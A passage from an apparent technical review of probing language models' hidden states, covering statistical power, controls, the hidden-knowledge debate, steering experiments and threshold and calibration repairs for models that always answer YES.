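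A probe can also score near chance because of when it reads the hidden states. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, tested whether a model's hidden states early in a long task predict failure. Two models attempted each of 500 tasks ten times, so the study could compare successful and failed attempts at the same task. Early in an attempt, AUCs were only 0.50 to 0.55.

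The result applies to the early part of an attempt, because the signal grew stronger later. It also rests on only 203 of the 500 tasks for one model and 174 for the other, because the rest did not have both a success and a failure to compare.

Statistical power is the chance of detecting a signal of a given size. For an uninformative probe, the standard error of the AUC is √((n₁ + n₀ + 1) / (12·n₁·n₀)), where n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of right and wrong prompts in the test set. The table uses this formula to estimate the smallest AUC that a test at the usual 5% level would detect four times out of five.

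| Prompts of each kind | Standard error at chance | Smallest AUC usually detected |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.075 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 0.041 | 0.61 |
| 600 | 0.017 | 0.55 |
| 800 | 0.014 | 0.54 |

With 30 prompts of each kind, a test would miss a probe as good as the one for short maze paths somewhat more than a fifth of the time. A probe of the model's answers has the same problem when the model almost always says YES. If the model answers NO to only 3 of 1,200 prompts, the standard error of the AUC is 0.17, so even an AUC of 0.8 could easily be luck.

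These figures assume independent prompts, so they may be too optimistic for the 1,200 logic prompts, which share 30 structures. The formula also accounts only for the size of the test set. A probe trained on too little data can score 0.5 on a very large test set. The confidence interval around that score would be narrow and accurate for the undertrained probe, but it would provide little evidence about the model.

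A probe's result also depends on the choice of questions. Kazei tested whether a probe could use hidden states to predict that a model is about to refuse a question rather than answer it wrongly. For Llama 3.2 3B, the probe beat the best prediction from the question's text by 2.2 percentage points on one set of questions, a margin no larger than the variation between parts of the data. On two other sets, the margin for the same model was 18 to 25 points.

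## What a successful probe does and does not show

A probe can miss a signal that the model has, but it can also score well when the model hasn't computed whether the prompt is right. A probe learns to predict labels, so it will use anything in the hidden state that correlates with them, such as the wording of a conclusion or the difficulty of a question. Controls can rule out many of these shortcuts, but a probe that passes them all still shows only that the hidden state contains the information. It doesn't show that the model uses this information or that the model's output lacks it.

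### Shuffled labels

One control is to assign the labels to the prompts at random, retrain the probe and test it on held-out cases. Ding and Zhang credit this control to Hewitt and Liang's *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). Random labels leave nothing to learn, so the new probe should score at chance. A higher score means the procedure inflates results, for example because the researcher tried many layers and kept the best test score.

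On the stories that contradict common sense, Ding and Zhang's real probes beat the shuffled-label probes by 30 to 36 percentage points. The real probes were at least 96.9% accurate, so the shuffled-label probes must have been right roughly 61–70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This suggests that probe accuracy is somewhat inflated, but far too little to explain the real probes' scores. Kazei used shuffled labels to measure how large a lead chance alone can produce, and concluded that leads of about one percentage point are no evidence of a signal.

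Shuffling the labels can't reveal that a probe has learned the wrong thing. Suppose every wrong conclusion about the parcels contains the word "not" and no right one does. A probe that detects "not" would score 100%. With shuffled labels it would drop to 50%, because shuffling breaks the labels' link to "not" as well as their link to validity. The probe would pass this control without detecting whether the conclusion follows from the premises.

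### Cues in the wording

A text-only baseline tests for such cues by training a classifier on the same labels, but with the text as input instead of the model's hidden states. On the logic prompts, Villuri and colleagues got an AUC of 0.759 from the overlap in wording between the conclusion and the premises, and 0.642 from a separate, general-purpose text encoder. The probe's AUC was 0.964, well above both.

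These baselines may be too weak to detect a cue that is easy to read from the model's hidden states. Villuri and colleagues therefore ran a stricter test on the same model. They removed the premises from the prompt and trained a probe on the hidden states for the conclusion alone. Nobody can work out whether a conclusion follows without the premises. Yet this candidate-only probe had an AUC of 0.817, compared with 0.962 for a probe trained with the premises included. When they substituted the premises of a different argument, the AUC was 0.828.

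The candidate-only score is about two thirds of the way from chance to the full score. Many altered conclusions sound odd on their own, especially those that negate a sensible statement, and the candidate-only AUC on negations was 0.933. It was only 0.592 on conclusions that swap two roles, which stay grammatical and use the same words. With the premises, the AUC on these role swaps was 0.915. They are therefore the best evidence from the logic task that the hidden states reflect whether a conclusion follows, although there are only 46 of them.

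Plausibility and logic overlap in the signal, because a probe that could detect only a real contradiction with the premises would also do well on negations. So we can't conclude that two thirds of the signal is plausibility and one third is logic.

The model's margin had an AUC of 0.887 without any fitting, so that result can't come from a cue learned from the labels. But the margin may still reflect how plausible the sentence is, because training on ordinary text could make YES less likely after an odd sentence whatever the premises are. Measuring the margin with the premises removed would show how much of the 0.887 depends on them.

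Holding out whole templates, as Villuri and colleagues did with their 30 logical structures, prevents a probe from exploiting the quirks of one template, but it does not remove cues that the templates share, such as the reversed polarity of most altered conclusions. Such a study therefore needs both held-out templates and a candidate-only probe. Kazei's questions come from 21 template files, and near-duplicates can appear in both the training and test data. Kazei argues that this overlap helps the text baselines at least as much as the probe, but did not rerun the analysis with whole files held out.

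A researcher can also write test prompts whose wording points to the wrong label. Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, trained probes to detect what a request requires of an AI assistant, such as looking up outside information or changing something in another system. In one of their 220 misleading requests, a user states that a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 cables, then asks how many it lists. The title suggests that the assistant needs to check live inventory, but the request already contains the answer.

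On these requests, probes on four models beat the best text baseline by 20 to 24 percentage points. This is strong evidence that simple word cues do not explain the probes' success. But the labels describe what a request means, and a model can represent that meaning without evaluating whether any claim is correct.

### Cues in the difficulty of a question

Many probes predict whether the model's own answer will be right. Such a probe can score well by detecting how difficult the question is. For example, if a test mixes easy questions about old events with questions about events after the model's training data ends, a probe could do well by recognising recent years. Kazei found that the recent questions could be identified from text features alone with 94–95% accuracy.

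Kazei therefore added obscure questions about older events, which the model often gets wrong despite their age, and compared each probe with the best of four text classifiers. The first classifier used the words of the question. The second used features such as the question's length and the year it mentions. The third added the subject area to those features, and the fourth also added a label for expected difficulty.

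For Qwen3-1.7B, the probe beat the best text classifier by 2.4 percentage points on all 784 questions and by 3.0 points on those about older events, but it did 2.5 points worse on the obscure questions. All three differences are within the variation between parts of the data, so on this question set the hidden states added little or no information beyond the question's text and category.

The result does not hold for every model or question set. On PopQA and TriviaQA, two public sets of factual questions, the probe for Qwen3-1.7B led by 4.4 and 9.6 points, compared with 24.9 and 21.3 for Llama 3.2 3B. Model size doesn't explain the difference, because Qwen3-4B is larger than the Llama model but its probe led by only 5.8 points on PopQA.

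Llama also refused 63% of the PopQA questions, compared with 2% for Qwen3-1.7B. Refusals counted as incorrect, so the Llama probe could have been predicting refusals rather than errors. When Kazei left the refusals out, the leads were still 20.8 and 17.7 points.

The signal in Llama was also less tied to particular questions. Its probes kept 81% of their advantage over always guessing the more common label when Kazei applied them to a different question set without retraining. For Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma 2 2B, the average advantage disappeared. Kazei suspects the difference comes from a stage of Llama 3's training that taught it to refuse questions it would otherwise answer wrongly. The model families differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't show whether that stage is the cause.

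### Cues in a written answer

If the model writes its answer in full, the form of the answer can reveal whether it is right. Villuri and colleagues asked models to write the conclusion of an argument instead of judging one, and had two stronger language models grade those conclusions. They compared probes with a classifier that used ten features of the visible answer, such as its length, format and completeness.

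| Grading of the answers | Ten surface features: AUC | Hidden-state probe: AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword overlap | 0.870 | 0.856 |
| Strict, by language models (Qwen3-4B) | 0.947 | 0.818 |
| Lenient, by language models (Qwen3-4B) | 0.970 | 0.837 |

Combining the surface features with the hidden states did not improve on these results. The models mostly failed by writing fragments and half-finished conclusions, so a classifier could spot a wrong answer without following the argument.

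The grading method can also create a false signal. The keyword method marked an answer correct if it shared enough words with the reference answer. It passed 15.7% of the answers, while the stricter graders passed 5.5%. Keyword overlap depends partly on an answer's length and form, which the hidden states encode, so a probe can predict the keyword label without detecting correctness. The false signal persisted when Villuri and colleagues tested the probes on new kinds of problem.

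Reading the hidden states before the model starts to write removes the answer's form as a cue, but a probe can still rely on the problem's difficulty. On new kinds of problem, a classifier given only four measures of difficulty, including the number of premises and the length of the prompt, did better than every probe trained on these states. The hidden states may still contain information about correctness, but this design can't demonstrate it. Asking for a one-word verdict on a claim in the prompt also removes the form cue, since YES looks the same whether it is right or wrong.

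### The dispute over hidden knowledge

When a probe does better than the model's own output, researchers often call the difference hidden knowledge. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad et al., 2025) probed the tokens that contain the answer and reported that models sometimes encode the right answer while writing a wrong one. However, *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026) points out that the same study's probes generalised to new datasets only slightly better than a baseline built from the output logits.

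Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) define hidden knowledge in *Inside-Out*. For each question, they collect right and wrong answers and measure how often a scoring method ranks a right answer above a wrong one. A model has hidden knowledge if some score computed from its hidden states does better on this measure than every score computed from its output probabilities.

One question asks which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares part of its name with a BMW engine. Pairing each of the two right answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. The table shows Gemma 2 9B's results.

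| Method of scoring an answer | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|
| Probability of writing the answer | 3 of 8 |
| The same, adjusted for length | 2 of 8 |
| Probability of "True" when asked if the answer is correct | 5 of 8 |
| Probe on the hidden states | 8 of 8 |

The probe's relative gap is its percentage improvement over the best output score. Here the probe gets eight pairs right and the best output score gets five, so the gap is 60%. Across about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, the average gap was 57% for Gemma, 48% for Mistral 7B and 14% for Llama 3 8B, or 40% on average across the three models. On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never wrote the right answer in 1,000 attempts.

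This design compares answers to the same question, so a probe cannot score higher by recognising easy questions. It also measures only the order of the scores, so the kind of threshold offset that made Qwen3-0.6B answer YES every time would not produce a gap. Gekhman and colleagues kept the people and things in the training questions out of the test questions, so the probe could not simply learn the facts from its labels.

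Villuri and colleagues argue that most of what earlier work called hidden knowledge is already in the output logits. On their logic prompts, the probe's relative gap over the margin was about 9% for Qwen3-0.6B and 1% for Qwen3-8B. The remainder is small but probably real, since a probe trained on other logical structures gave the right verdict on 63.4% of the 82 prompts that Qwen3-4B got wrong.

Villuri and colleagues' general claim goes further than their evidence. Gekhman and colleagues used the probability of "True", which is much the same kind of score as a YES/NO margin. It was the best output score in every setting, and the probe still beat it. The results may differ because the tasks do. Villuri and colleagues had models judge a conclusion from premises in the prompt, and did not test recall of facts such as who wrote an obscure book.

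The probe also has the advantage of learning from labelled examples, which the output scores in both studies lack. Li and colleagues removed this advantage by training a baseline on the same labels, using the prompt, the answer and its form, the token probabilities, and the agreement among repeated answers. They then measured how much adding the hidden states improved detection of wrong answers on cybersecurity tasks. The tasks were to recall the identifier of a known weakness or attack technique, or to answer multiple-choice questions.

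| Model and task | Baseline AUC | Hidden states alone | Both together | Gain over baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, recall | 0.9889 | 0.9438 | 0.9905 | 0.0016 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, recall | 0.9712 | 0.9148 | 0.9752 | 0.0040 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, multiple choice | 0.8198 | 0.8292 | 0.8487 | 0.0289 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, multiple choice | 0.7465 | 0.7916 | 0.8061 | 0.0596 |

The first probe reached an AUC of 0.94 but added almost nothing to the baseline. The recall task counted an answer as wrong if it contained an identifier that doesn't exist, and the identifier alone predicted Qwen2.5-7B's errors with an AUC of 0.98, which left little room for improvement. The multiple-choice gains are larger, but they also depend on the baseline. Llama usually explained its choice, and when Li and colleagues added the full reply to the baseline, the gain from Llama's hidden states fell from 0.0596 to 0.0387.

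A weak baseline can make the gap look much larger. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) took the average difference between the hidden states for right and wrong answers to 50 questions, then scored new answers by how far their hidden states extended in that direction. On a set of science questions, this method picked the right answer 61.1% of the time for Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with 41.0% for picking the answer text with the highest probability. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the method was more accurate than that baseline by 38 to 52 percentage points across five models.

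The probability of an answer's text also depends on its length and wording, so it can understate what the model's output reveals. In Gekhman and colleagues' study, this score did worse than the probability of "True" in every setting. Armstrong and colleagues mainly compare their direction with this score, so the direction's large leads are weak evidence of hidden knowledge.

Gekhman and colleagues still provide good evidence of a gap in factual recall, though part of that gap may come from the probe's training. The evidence suggests the gap is much smaller when a model judges a claim from information in the prompt, the task on which Qwen3-0.6B always gave the same answer.

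### Comparing a model with its peers

If a probe predicts a model's mistakes, it may be using information about that model or only about the question. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues (2026) tested this by predicting one model's mistakes from another model's hidden states. They used Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, with three sets of factual questions and two of maths problems.

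On the full test sets, a model's own hidden states had little or no advantage. The models were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths problems, so information about one model's success also helped to predict another's. Ashuach and colleagues then looked only at questions where one model was right and the other wrong. There, a model's own states did about 5% better on factual questions but had no consistent advantage in maths.

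Part of the factual advantage may come from how the questions were selected. When the two models disagree, anything in the other model's hidden states that predicts that model's own success points to the wrong label. Still, the advantage appeared for all three models on all three factual sets and not in maths. This fits the idea that each model has some information about whether it can recall a particular fact.

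Whether a prompt is correct depends on its text, so any model that can follow the argument may represent it. Qwen3-0.6B answered YES to all of Villuri and colleagues' logic prompts, so its mistakes were exactly the prompts with invalid conclusions. Probes for prompt correctness reached an AUC of 0.964 on Qwen3-0.6B's hidden states and 0.990 on Phi-3.5-mini's. Since another model's hidden states predicted Qwen3-0.6B's mistakes better than its own did, the 0.964 can't be evidence of self-knowledge.

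### Information the model holds and information it uses

A probe finds a correlation between hidden states and labels. To learn whether the model's output depends on that information, a researcher has to change the hidden state and see what happens to the output.

Ding and Zhang did this with Qwen2.5-7B and 30 pairs of causal questions, each pair asking about the same two events in opposite directions. They measured how much the model's next-token probabilities differed within each pair. When they removed from the hidden state the direction along which such pairs differed most, this difference shrank by 96.3%. Removing a random direction had almost no effect, and removing a direction derived from nonsense questions reduced the difference by 31.7%.

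The output therefore depends on that direction, but the evidence that the direction represents a verdict is weaker. Ding and Zhang chose the direction because it captured the difference between the paired questions, and they removed it at layer 27 of a 28-layer network, where little computation remains, so it is unsurprising that the outputs became more alike. They also tried LEACE, which is designed to erase everything a linear probe could use to predict the label, and it reduced the difference by only 21.6%. Most of the effect therefore seems to come from something other than the information a linear probe can use.

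Pushing the hidden state along the same direction did not reliably change the answers. Even a push of two standard deviations changed accuracy by at most 2.5 percentage points. Ding and Zhang describe this as a failure to detect an effect, not proof that there is none.

Replacing the whole hidden state did change the answers. Ding and Zhang took 42 questions that the model had answered wrongly, in their view because the story contradicted common sense. They replaced the hidden state at the last prompt token in layer 27 with the one from a matching question whose story agreed with common sense. This corrected 57.1% of the answers, more than control replacements did.

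A hidden state so close to the output largely determines the answer, so substituting one from another question may simply have carried over that question's answer. All 42 original answers were wrong, so every switch between Yes and No counted as a correction. The result does not show that the model had a correct verdict of its own.

Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, looked for a direction that would correct a type of mistake on medical exam questions called overthinking. In this pattern, Llama 3.1 8B answers a question correctly in at least six of ten attempts but reasons its way to a wrong answer in another. A probe distinguished these failures from others with 71.6% accuracy. Liu then tried 29 ways of shifting the hidden states on 1,273 questions, and none meaningfully improved accuracy. The same method did change how often the model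 refused requests, so the code was working.

Erasing the overthinking direction made the model 3.6 percentage points worse, while erasing random directions did not. Liu concludes that the signal is entangled with information the model needs to answer, since the direction overlaps heavily with the general difference between right and wrong answers. This is a reasonable explanation, but the probe was weak. Its balanced accuracy was 62.3%, and always guessing the more common kind of failure would have been right 66.7% of the time. Failing to steer the model with such a weak signal is limited evidence about a verdict that a probe can read with an AUC of 0.96.

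In experiments on Qwen3-1.7B, Kazei took questions the model had answered wrongly and pushed its hidden state toward refusal just before it replied. The share of replies that opened like a refusal rose from 10% to 97%, although only 30% ended up as refusals. Pushing along the correctness direction had no comparable effect. It changed few answers, and about as many whichever way Kazei pushed.

Kazei's explanation is that a model can always begin a refusal, but a general push can't supply the particular fact that a right answer requires. Even for refusals, a probe that classified well did not always work well for changing the output. A probe that Kazei fitted to the hidden states before their final rescaling separated refusals from wrong answers just as well, but pushing along its direction had half the effect.

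A fixed push is a poor test for a yes-or-no judge for another reason. The margin is h·u, where h is the final hidden state and u is a fixed direction, so adding the same vector v to every final hidden state changes every margin by the same amount, v·u. This has the same effect as moving the threshold, which can undo an offset but can't show whether the model uses its information about validity. A push at an earlier layer can affect prompts differently, because the later layers process the changed states.

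A better test would change each prompt by a different amount. A researcher could take a valid conclusion and its altered version, swap the parts of their hidden states that lie along the probe's direction, and check whether the valid conclusion now gets the lower margin. In Qwen3-0.6B, both answers would probably remain YES even if the order of the margins reversed, so the test would have to measure the margins rather than the answers.

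## Which repairs restore informative answers, and what their success shows

Each repair for a constant answer changes one part of the path from prompt to answer, so if the answers become informative, the fault was probably in that part. A new threshold does not change the order of the margins, so it can only reveal information that the margins already contain. Worked examples and step-by-step reasoning also change the hidden states, so they may help the model judge better.

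Villuri and colleagues tried five repairs on Qwen3-0.6B, which had answered YES to every logic prompt.

| Repair | Accuracy | Can it reorder the prompts' scores? | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | | |
| Threshold estimated from placeholder text | 55.9% | No | A few extra runs |
| Threshold fitted to labels | 81.0% | No | Labelled prompts |
| Threshold at the median margin | 81.0% | No | The share of right prompts |
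| Four worked examples | 81.4% | Yes | Four labelled examples |
| Reasoning before answering | 90.2% | Yes | An allowance of 2,048 tokens |

### Moving the threshold

The new rule is to answer YES if the margin exceeds a value τ, and NO otherwise. Villuri and colleagues fitted τ on 29 of the 30 logical structures, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for every structure. The fitted value stayed within about 0.02 of 2.93. Fitting a slope as well did not help, because a positive slope rescales the margins without changing their order.

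Setting τ at the median margin gave the same accuracy without any labels. This threshold makes half the answers YES, which suits a test set where half the conclusions are valid.

No threshold could do much better than 81% with these margins. Their class separation d′ is about 1.72, so in the bell-curve approximation wrong prompts centre on 0 and right prompts on 1.72, both with a standard deviation of 1. With equal numbers of each, the best threshold is halfway between the centres, at 0.86. A right prompt falls above it, and a wrong prompt below it, with the same probability:

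best accuracy = Φ(d′/2) = Φ(0.86) ≈ 80.5%

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Raising the threshold would catch a few more wrong prompts but reject a larger number of right ones, and lowering it would also add more errors than it removes. The measured 81.0% is within sampling error of this ceiling.

The same formula works reasonably well on the grid task. Qwen3-1.7B's margins had an AUC of 0.799, which implies a maximum accuracy of about 72%, and a fitted threshold raised the model's accuracy from 52.5% to 70.9%. On the logic prompts, Qwen3-4B's margins were already close to centred, and a new threshold raised its accuracy only from 92.3% to 92.7%.

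This repair's success shows that Qwen3-0.6B's margins carried information about the labels, though some of that information may reflect how plausible a conclusion sounds rather than whether it follows from the premises.

### What a threshold assumes

The median is an appropriate threshold only if half the prompts are right. Suppose 90% of them are right and the class separation is still 1.72. The median would then reject almost half of the right prompts, and accuracy would be about 59%, compared with 90% for a model that always answers YES. Choosing τ so that 90% of the answers are YES would make the answers informative but raise accuracy to only about 91%, one point above always answering YES.

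A threshold also depends on the wording of the question. When Villuri and colleagues applied a threshold from one phrasing to another, accuracy was 77–83% if the two phrasings had similar offsets, but only 63–75% if the offsets differed by two standard deviations. Fitting a new threshold for each prompt format removed most of the sensitivity to wording. For Qwen3-4B, the standard deviation of accuracy across formats fell from 10.7 to 2.2 percentage points.

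### One offset for each label

A single threshold is not enough for three possible answers, so Yan and colleagues add a fixed number, or offset, to each label's score. Adding the same number to all three would not change the model's answer, so they set one offset to zero and fit the other two. The table shows the effect on the earlier problem, where the right answer was "true" but the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model chose "unknown".

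| | "unknown" | "true" | "false" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score before correction | −3.49 | −5.89 | −6.18 |
| Amount added | 0 | +3.25 | +1.55 |
| Score after correction | −3.49 | −2.64 | −4.63 |

Fitting the offsets requires a set of problems but not their correct answers. Yan and colleagues try many pairs of offsets and keep the pair that brings the frequencies of the three answers closest to an assumed mix of one third each. They then apply the same offsets to a separate set of problems.

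The next table gives accuracy before and after this correction on the invented-category problems with reworded rules, ProofWriter (deductions written in ordinary English) and ANLI. Results for 25 examples are averages over 30 random samples.

| Task | Model size | No offsets | Fitted on 25 examples | Fitted on 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented categories | 2 billion | 33.3% | 37.9% | 38.1% |
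| Invented categories | 4 billion | 33.3% | 54.9% | 57.0% |
| Invented categories | 9 billion | 33.3% | 58.0% | 60.2% |
| ProofWriter | 4 billion | 33.3% | 64.1% | 64.4% |
| ProofWriter | 9 billion | 33.4% | 67.5% | 67.7% |
| ANLI | 4 billion | 44.5% | 55.9% | 57.4% |
| ANLI | 9 billion | 63.8% | 62.0% | 63.8% |

Yan and colleagues summarise the benefit as 9 to 34 points from as few as 25 unlabelled examples, but that range leaves out the weakest results. The 2-billion-parameter model gained less than 5 points on the invented categories, and the 9-billion-parameter model gained nothing on ANLI, where its answers had not collapsed.

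On the invented categories, the 2-billion-parameter model's correction fixed 272 wrong answers and made 224 right answers wrong. The 9-billion-parameter model's correction fixed 371 and made 102 wrong. A probe on the smaller model's hidden states was right 66.1% of the time, so those states held much more information than the model's answer scores did. Offsets raised the same model's accuracy to 55.9% on ProofWriter, so size alone does not explain its small gain on the invented categories.

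### Telling recovery from a balanced count

Fitting offsets this way guarantees a more even mix of answers, but not better ones, since random answers could have the same mix.

Yan and colleagues therefore use a permutation test. They shuffle the corrected answers among the problems and score them again. Shuffling preserves how often each answer occurs but breaks its connection to the problem. On ProofWriter, the 9-billion-parameter model's corrected answers were 67.7% accurate, while 95% of the shuffled versions scored between 30.4% and 36.3%.

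On a balanced test set, shuffled answers always average one-third accuracy, so the shuffling test mainly shows how high they could score by chance. The test is more useful when the labels are uneven. Among the 645 invented-category problems that a word-count classifier got wrong, always answering "unknown" was right 46.8% of the time. The 9-billion-parameter model's corrected answers were right on about 59%, roughly 21 points more than shuffled answers. This is good evidence that its scores depended on the individual problem and not just on simple word cues.

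Two Pythia models failed the test on ProofWriter. The 410-million-parameter model's accuracy went from 32.8% to 35.3%, and the 12-billion-parameter model's went from 34.3% to 33.5%. Neither result was distinguishable from shuffled answers. Small size does not explain the failures, since offsets raised OLMo-2-1B's accuracy from 36.2% to 56.6%.

A probe on the larger Pythia model reached about 65% on ProofWriter. The failed repair therefore shows only that fixed offsets could not recover an answer from the model's own scores, not that the hidden states lacked information about the answer.

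All of these test sets were balanced, as the method assumed. When Yan and colleagues deliberately assumed a somewhat different mix, the 4- and 9-billion-parameter models still gained at least 19 points on the invented categories and 28 on ProofWriter. They did not test the method on data whose true mix was uneven or unknown.

### Estimating the bias from an empty input

*Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier correction that needs neither labels nor a sample of real questions. The paper studied GPT-3, which often favoured one label when it classified text from a few examples. With one sentiment prompt, GPT-3 gave many negative film reviews a high probability of being "Positive". Raising the cutoff for "Positive" from 0.5 to 0.68 would have made it right on 94% of the reviews.

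To estimate the bias without labeled examples, Zhao and colleagues replace the review with a content-free input such as "N/A". An unbiased model should then give "Positive" and "Negative" equal probabilities, but with one prompt, GPT-3 gave "Positive" 61.8%. They correct for this by dividing each label's probability on a real review by its probability on the content-free input, so "Positive" wins only if its original probability is above 61.8%. This moves the threshold on the margin from 0 to ln(0.618/0.382), or 0.48.

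The method averages the results of three content-free inputs. It improved accuracy by up to 30 points. With eight examples in the prompt, it raised the accuracy of a 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 on film reviews from 54.0% to 82.0%.

On Qwen3-0.6B's logic prompts, the method reached only 55.9%. By the bell-curve approximation, a threshold about 1.5 standard deviations from the best position would give that accuracy. Villuri and colleagues found that changing the placeholder moved the estimated threshold by two standard deviations, and concluded that the model's offset depends on having real content in the prompt.

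Guo and Yuan found a similar weakness in prompts with worked examples. Content-free calibration repaired 16 of their 45 collapsed cases, while subtracting the average margin over real queries restored accuracy in 36. Placeholder inputs are easy to produce, but real queries seem to give a better estimate of a model's bias on such queries.

### Averaging over a balanced set

Bhatt and Ivanova's method, RBCorr, uses a set of real questions in which each option is correct equally often. It averages each option's log probability over this set, then subtracts that average from the option's log probability on new questions. For a YES/NO judge, this puts the threshold halfway between the average margins of right and wrong prompts. If 90% of the prompts in the set were right, the threshold would be much closer to the average margin of right prompts. Balancing the set requires labels, but about 100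 questions were enough for stable results.

The table compares three corrections on Llama 3.1 8B. Batch calibration subtracts averages over an unlabelled batch of questions.

| Questions | Version | Uncorrected | Content-free | Batch | RBCorr |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension, yes or no | Base | 59.0% | 70.8% | 85.5% | 87.9% |
| Properties of things, yes or no | Instruct | 86.3% | 86.2% | 86.3% | 86.3% |
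| Entailment, three options | Base | 49.0% | 60.7% | 53.3% | 54.4% |
| Humanities exam, four options | Base | 52.5% | 42.5% | 52.1% | 51.8% |

The reading-comprehension result confirms that the base model's ranking was good even though its answers were lopsided. On the property questions, the instruct model had little bias to remove, so its accuracy stayed the same. Content-free calibration did best on entailment but lowered accuracy by ten points on the humanities exam, where it made the bias worse.

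Corrections rarely transferred. Bhatt and Ivanova counted a transfer as successful if it kept at least 80% of both the accuracy gain and the bias reduction. By this measure, 22% of transfers between sets of questions succeeded, as did 10% of transfers between models or between prompt formats.

### What offsets leave behind

Even well-chosen offsets recover only part of the information a probe can read. Peng and Nuchged (2026) measured the remaining gap in *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models*. They asked five audio-input models whether speakers in two collections of recordings sounded happy, sad, angry or neutral. They estimated offsets from unlabelled recordings and added them to the four options' logits while each model wrote its answer.

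Accuracy improved by 1 to 14 points in all ten combinations of model and collection. To see how much further the logits could raise accuracy, Peng and Nuchged also used labelled data to fit a rule that could reweight the logits as well as shift them. The offsets achieved between 27% and 87% of that rule's improvement.

Even that rule made little difference for Phi-4-MM. The model answered 27.9% of one collection correctly, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Offsets added 4.0 points and the fitted rule reached 35.4%, while a probe on the hidden state reached 72.2%. The four logits therefore lacked most of the information the probe used, at least in a form a linear rule could use. Recovering it would require changing how the model turns its hidden state into an answer.

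### Worked examples

Four worked examples raised Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy to about the level a fitted threshold achieved. Villuri and colleagues took the examples from two of the logical structures and tested the model on the other 28. They measured each prompt's margin with and without the examples.

| Measurement on 1,120 prompts | Without examples | With four examples |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold offset (standard deviations) | +4.64 | +0.01 |
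| Share of margins above zero | 100% | 52.2% |
| Margin AUC | 0.880 | 0.893 |
| Forced-choice accuracy | 50.0% | 81.9% |

The AUC barely changed, so the examples worked almost entirely by recentring the margins. An AUC of 0.893 implies an accuracy ceiling of 81.0%, very near the measured accuracy. Some prompts moved up or down the ranking, and the new ranking had a correlation of 0.79 with the original. The examples therefore changed more than the threshold, but these other changes did little to separate right prompts from wrong ones.

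Worked examples can also create the bias they are meant to remove. Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-3 three positive reviews followed by one negative, and it answered "Negative" almost 90% of the time. With a different prompt, reversing the order of two examples lowered its accuracy from 88.5% to 51.3%.

Balancing the example labels does not always stop a model from giving the same answer to every query. One of Guo and Yuan's models tended to answer "safe" when the prompt contained no examples. With four or more examples, it answered "unsafe" to every query, regardless of the examples' order.

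Giving a model one example in the prompt may be worse than giving it none. *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?*, a 2026 study of entailment questions, found that on one dataset Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2 gave a more balanced mix of answers with no examples than with any single example.

*In-Context Fixation* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in which examples dominated by one label reduced accuracy to 0% in models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. One corrective example placed just before the question raised accuracy to 100%, but the same example at the start of the list had no effect. Content-free calibration fixed the problem on arithmetic but left a 40-point loss on a task about categories, so an offset was only part of the fault there.

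### New answer words

Changing the answer words changes the direction u along which the margin measures the hidden state. It also changes the prompt, and therefore the hidden state. If accuracy improves, the new words may have removed an offset, improved the ranking, or both.

The obvious labels are not always the best. When Guo and Yuan used "positive" and "negative" as the labels for film reviews, four of the five models answered "positive" 88–91% of the time. Only one of the 20 pairs they tried, "strong" and "weak", worked for every model.

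New answer words can also damage the ranking. *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026) made "No" the answer that meant "correct". The verdict's AUC was then 0.802 for Qwen2.5-14B but 0.479, no better than chance, for Llama 3.1 8B. When "0" meant "correct" instead, Llama's AUC was 0.754.

Dong and colleagues used reversed questions, such as whether using a tool was a mistake, to separate a preference for "No" from reluctance to act. A preference for "No" that raises the threshold for acting by b in the original question lowers it by b in the reversed one, so averaging the two thresholds cancels b. For four of the 16 models tested, this preference explained almost all of their reluctance to act. The other twelve remained reluctant after the correction, so changing the answer words alone would not have removed their reluctance.

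### Reasoning before answering

When Qwen3-0.6B could reason before answering, it was right 90.2% of the time. This is nine points above the ceiling for its original margins, so recentring can't explain the whole improvement. It is also almost the same as the probe's 89.8%, so reasoning may merely have helped the model express a verdict already present in its hidden states.

The counts of YES and NO suggest that it did more. After reasoning, the model answered YES 701 times and NO 495 times, with four replies unaccounted for. If those four count as errors, the model accepted about 108 of the 600 altered conclusions but rejected only about five of the valid ones. Dong and colleagues give the standard formula for the class separation of yes-or-no answers:

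d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

H is the share of right prompts that get YES, and FA is the share of wrong prompts that do. With H at about 0.99 and FA at 0.18, d′ is about 3.2, compared with 1.72 for the original margins and 2.28 along the probe's direction. The estimate is rough because it assumes bell curves and depends on very few rejected valid conclusions. Still, it suggests that reasoning added useful computation, while a remaining bias toward YES limited accuracy to the probe's level.

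Villuri and colleagues also think added computation is likely but leave the mechanism open. The long grid paths would be a stronger test, because the probe found almost nothing there. If reasoning produced correct answers on those prompts, it would be hard to argue that the reasoning had only revealed an existing verdict.

Reasoning does not always make a model's answers less biased. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) compared reasoning models with similar non-reasoning models from four families on tests of cognitive bias. The reasoning models were no less biased in any family, and bias did not reliably shrink with longer reasoning in any model.

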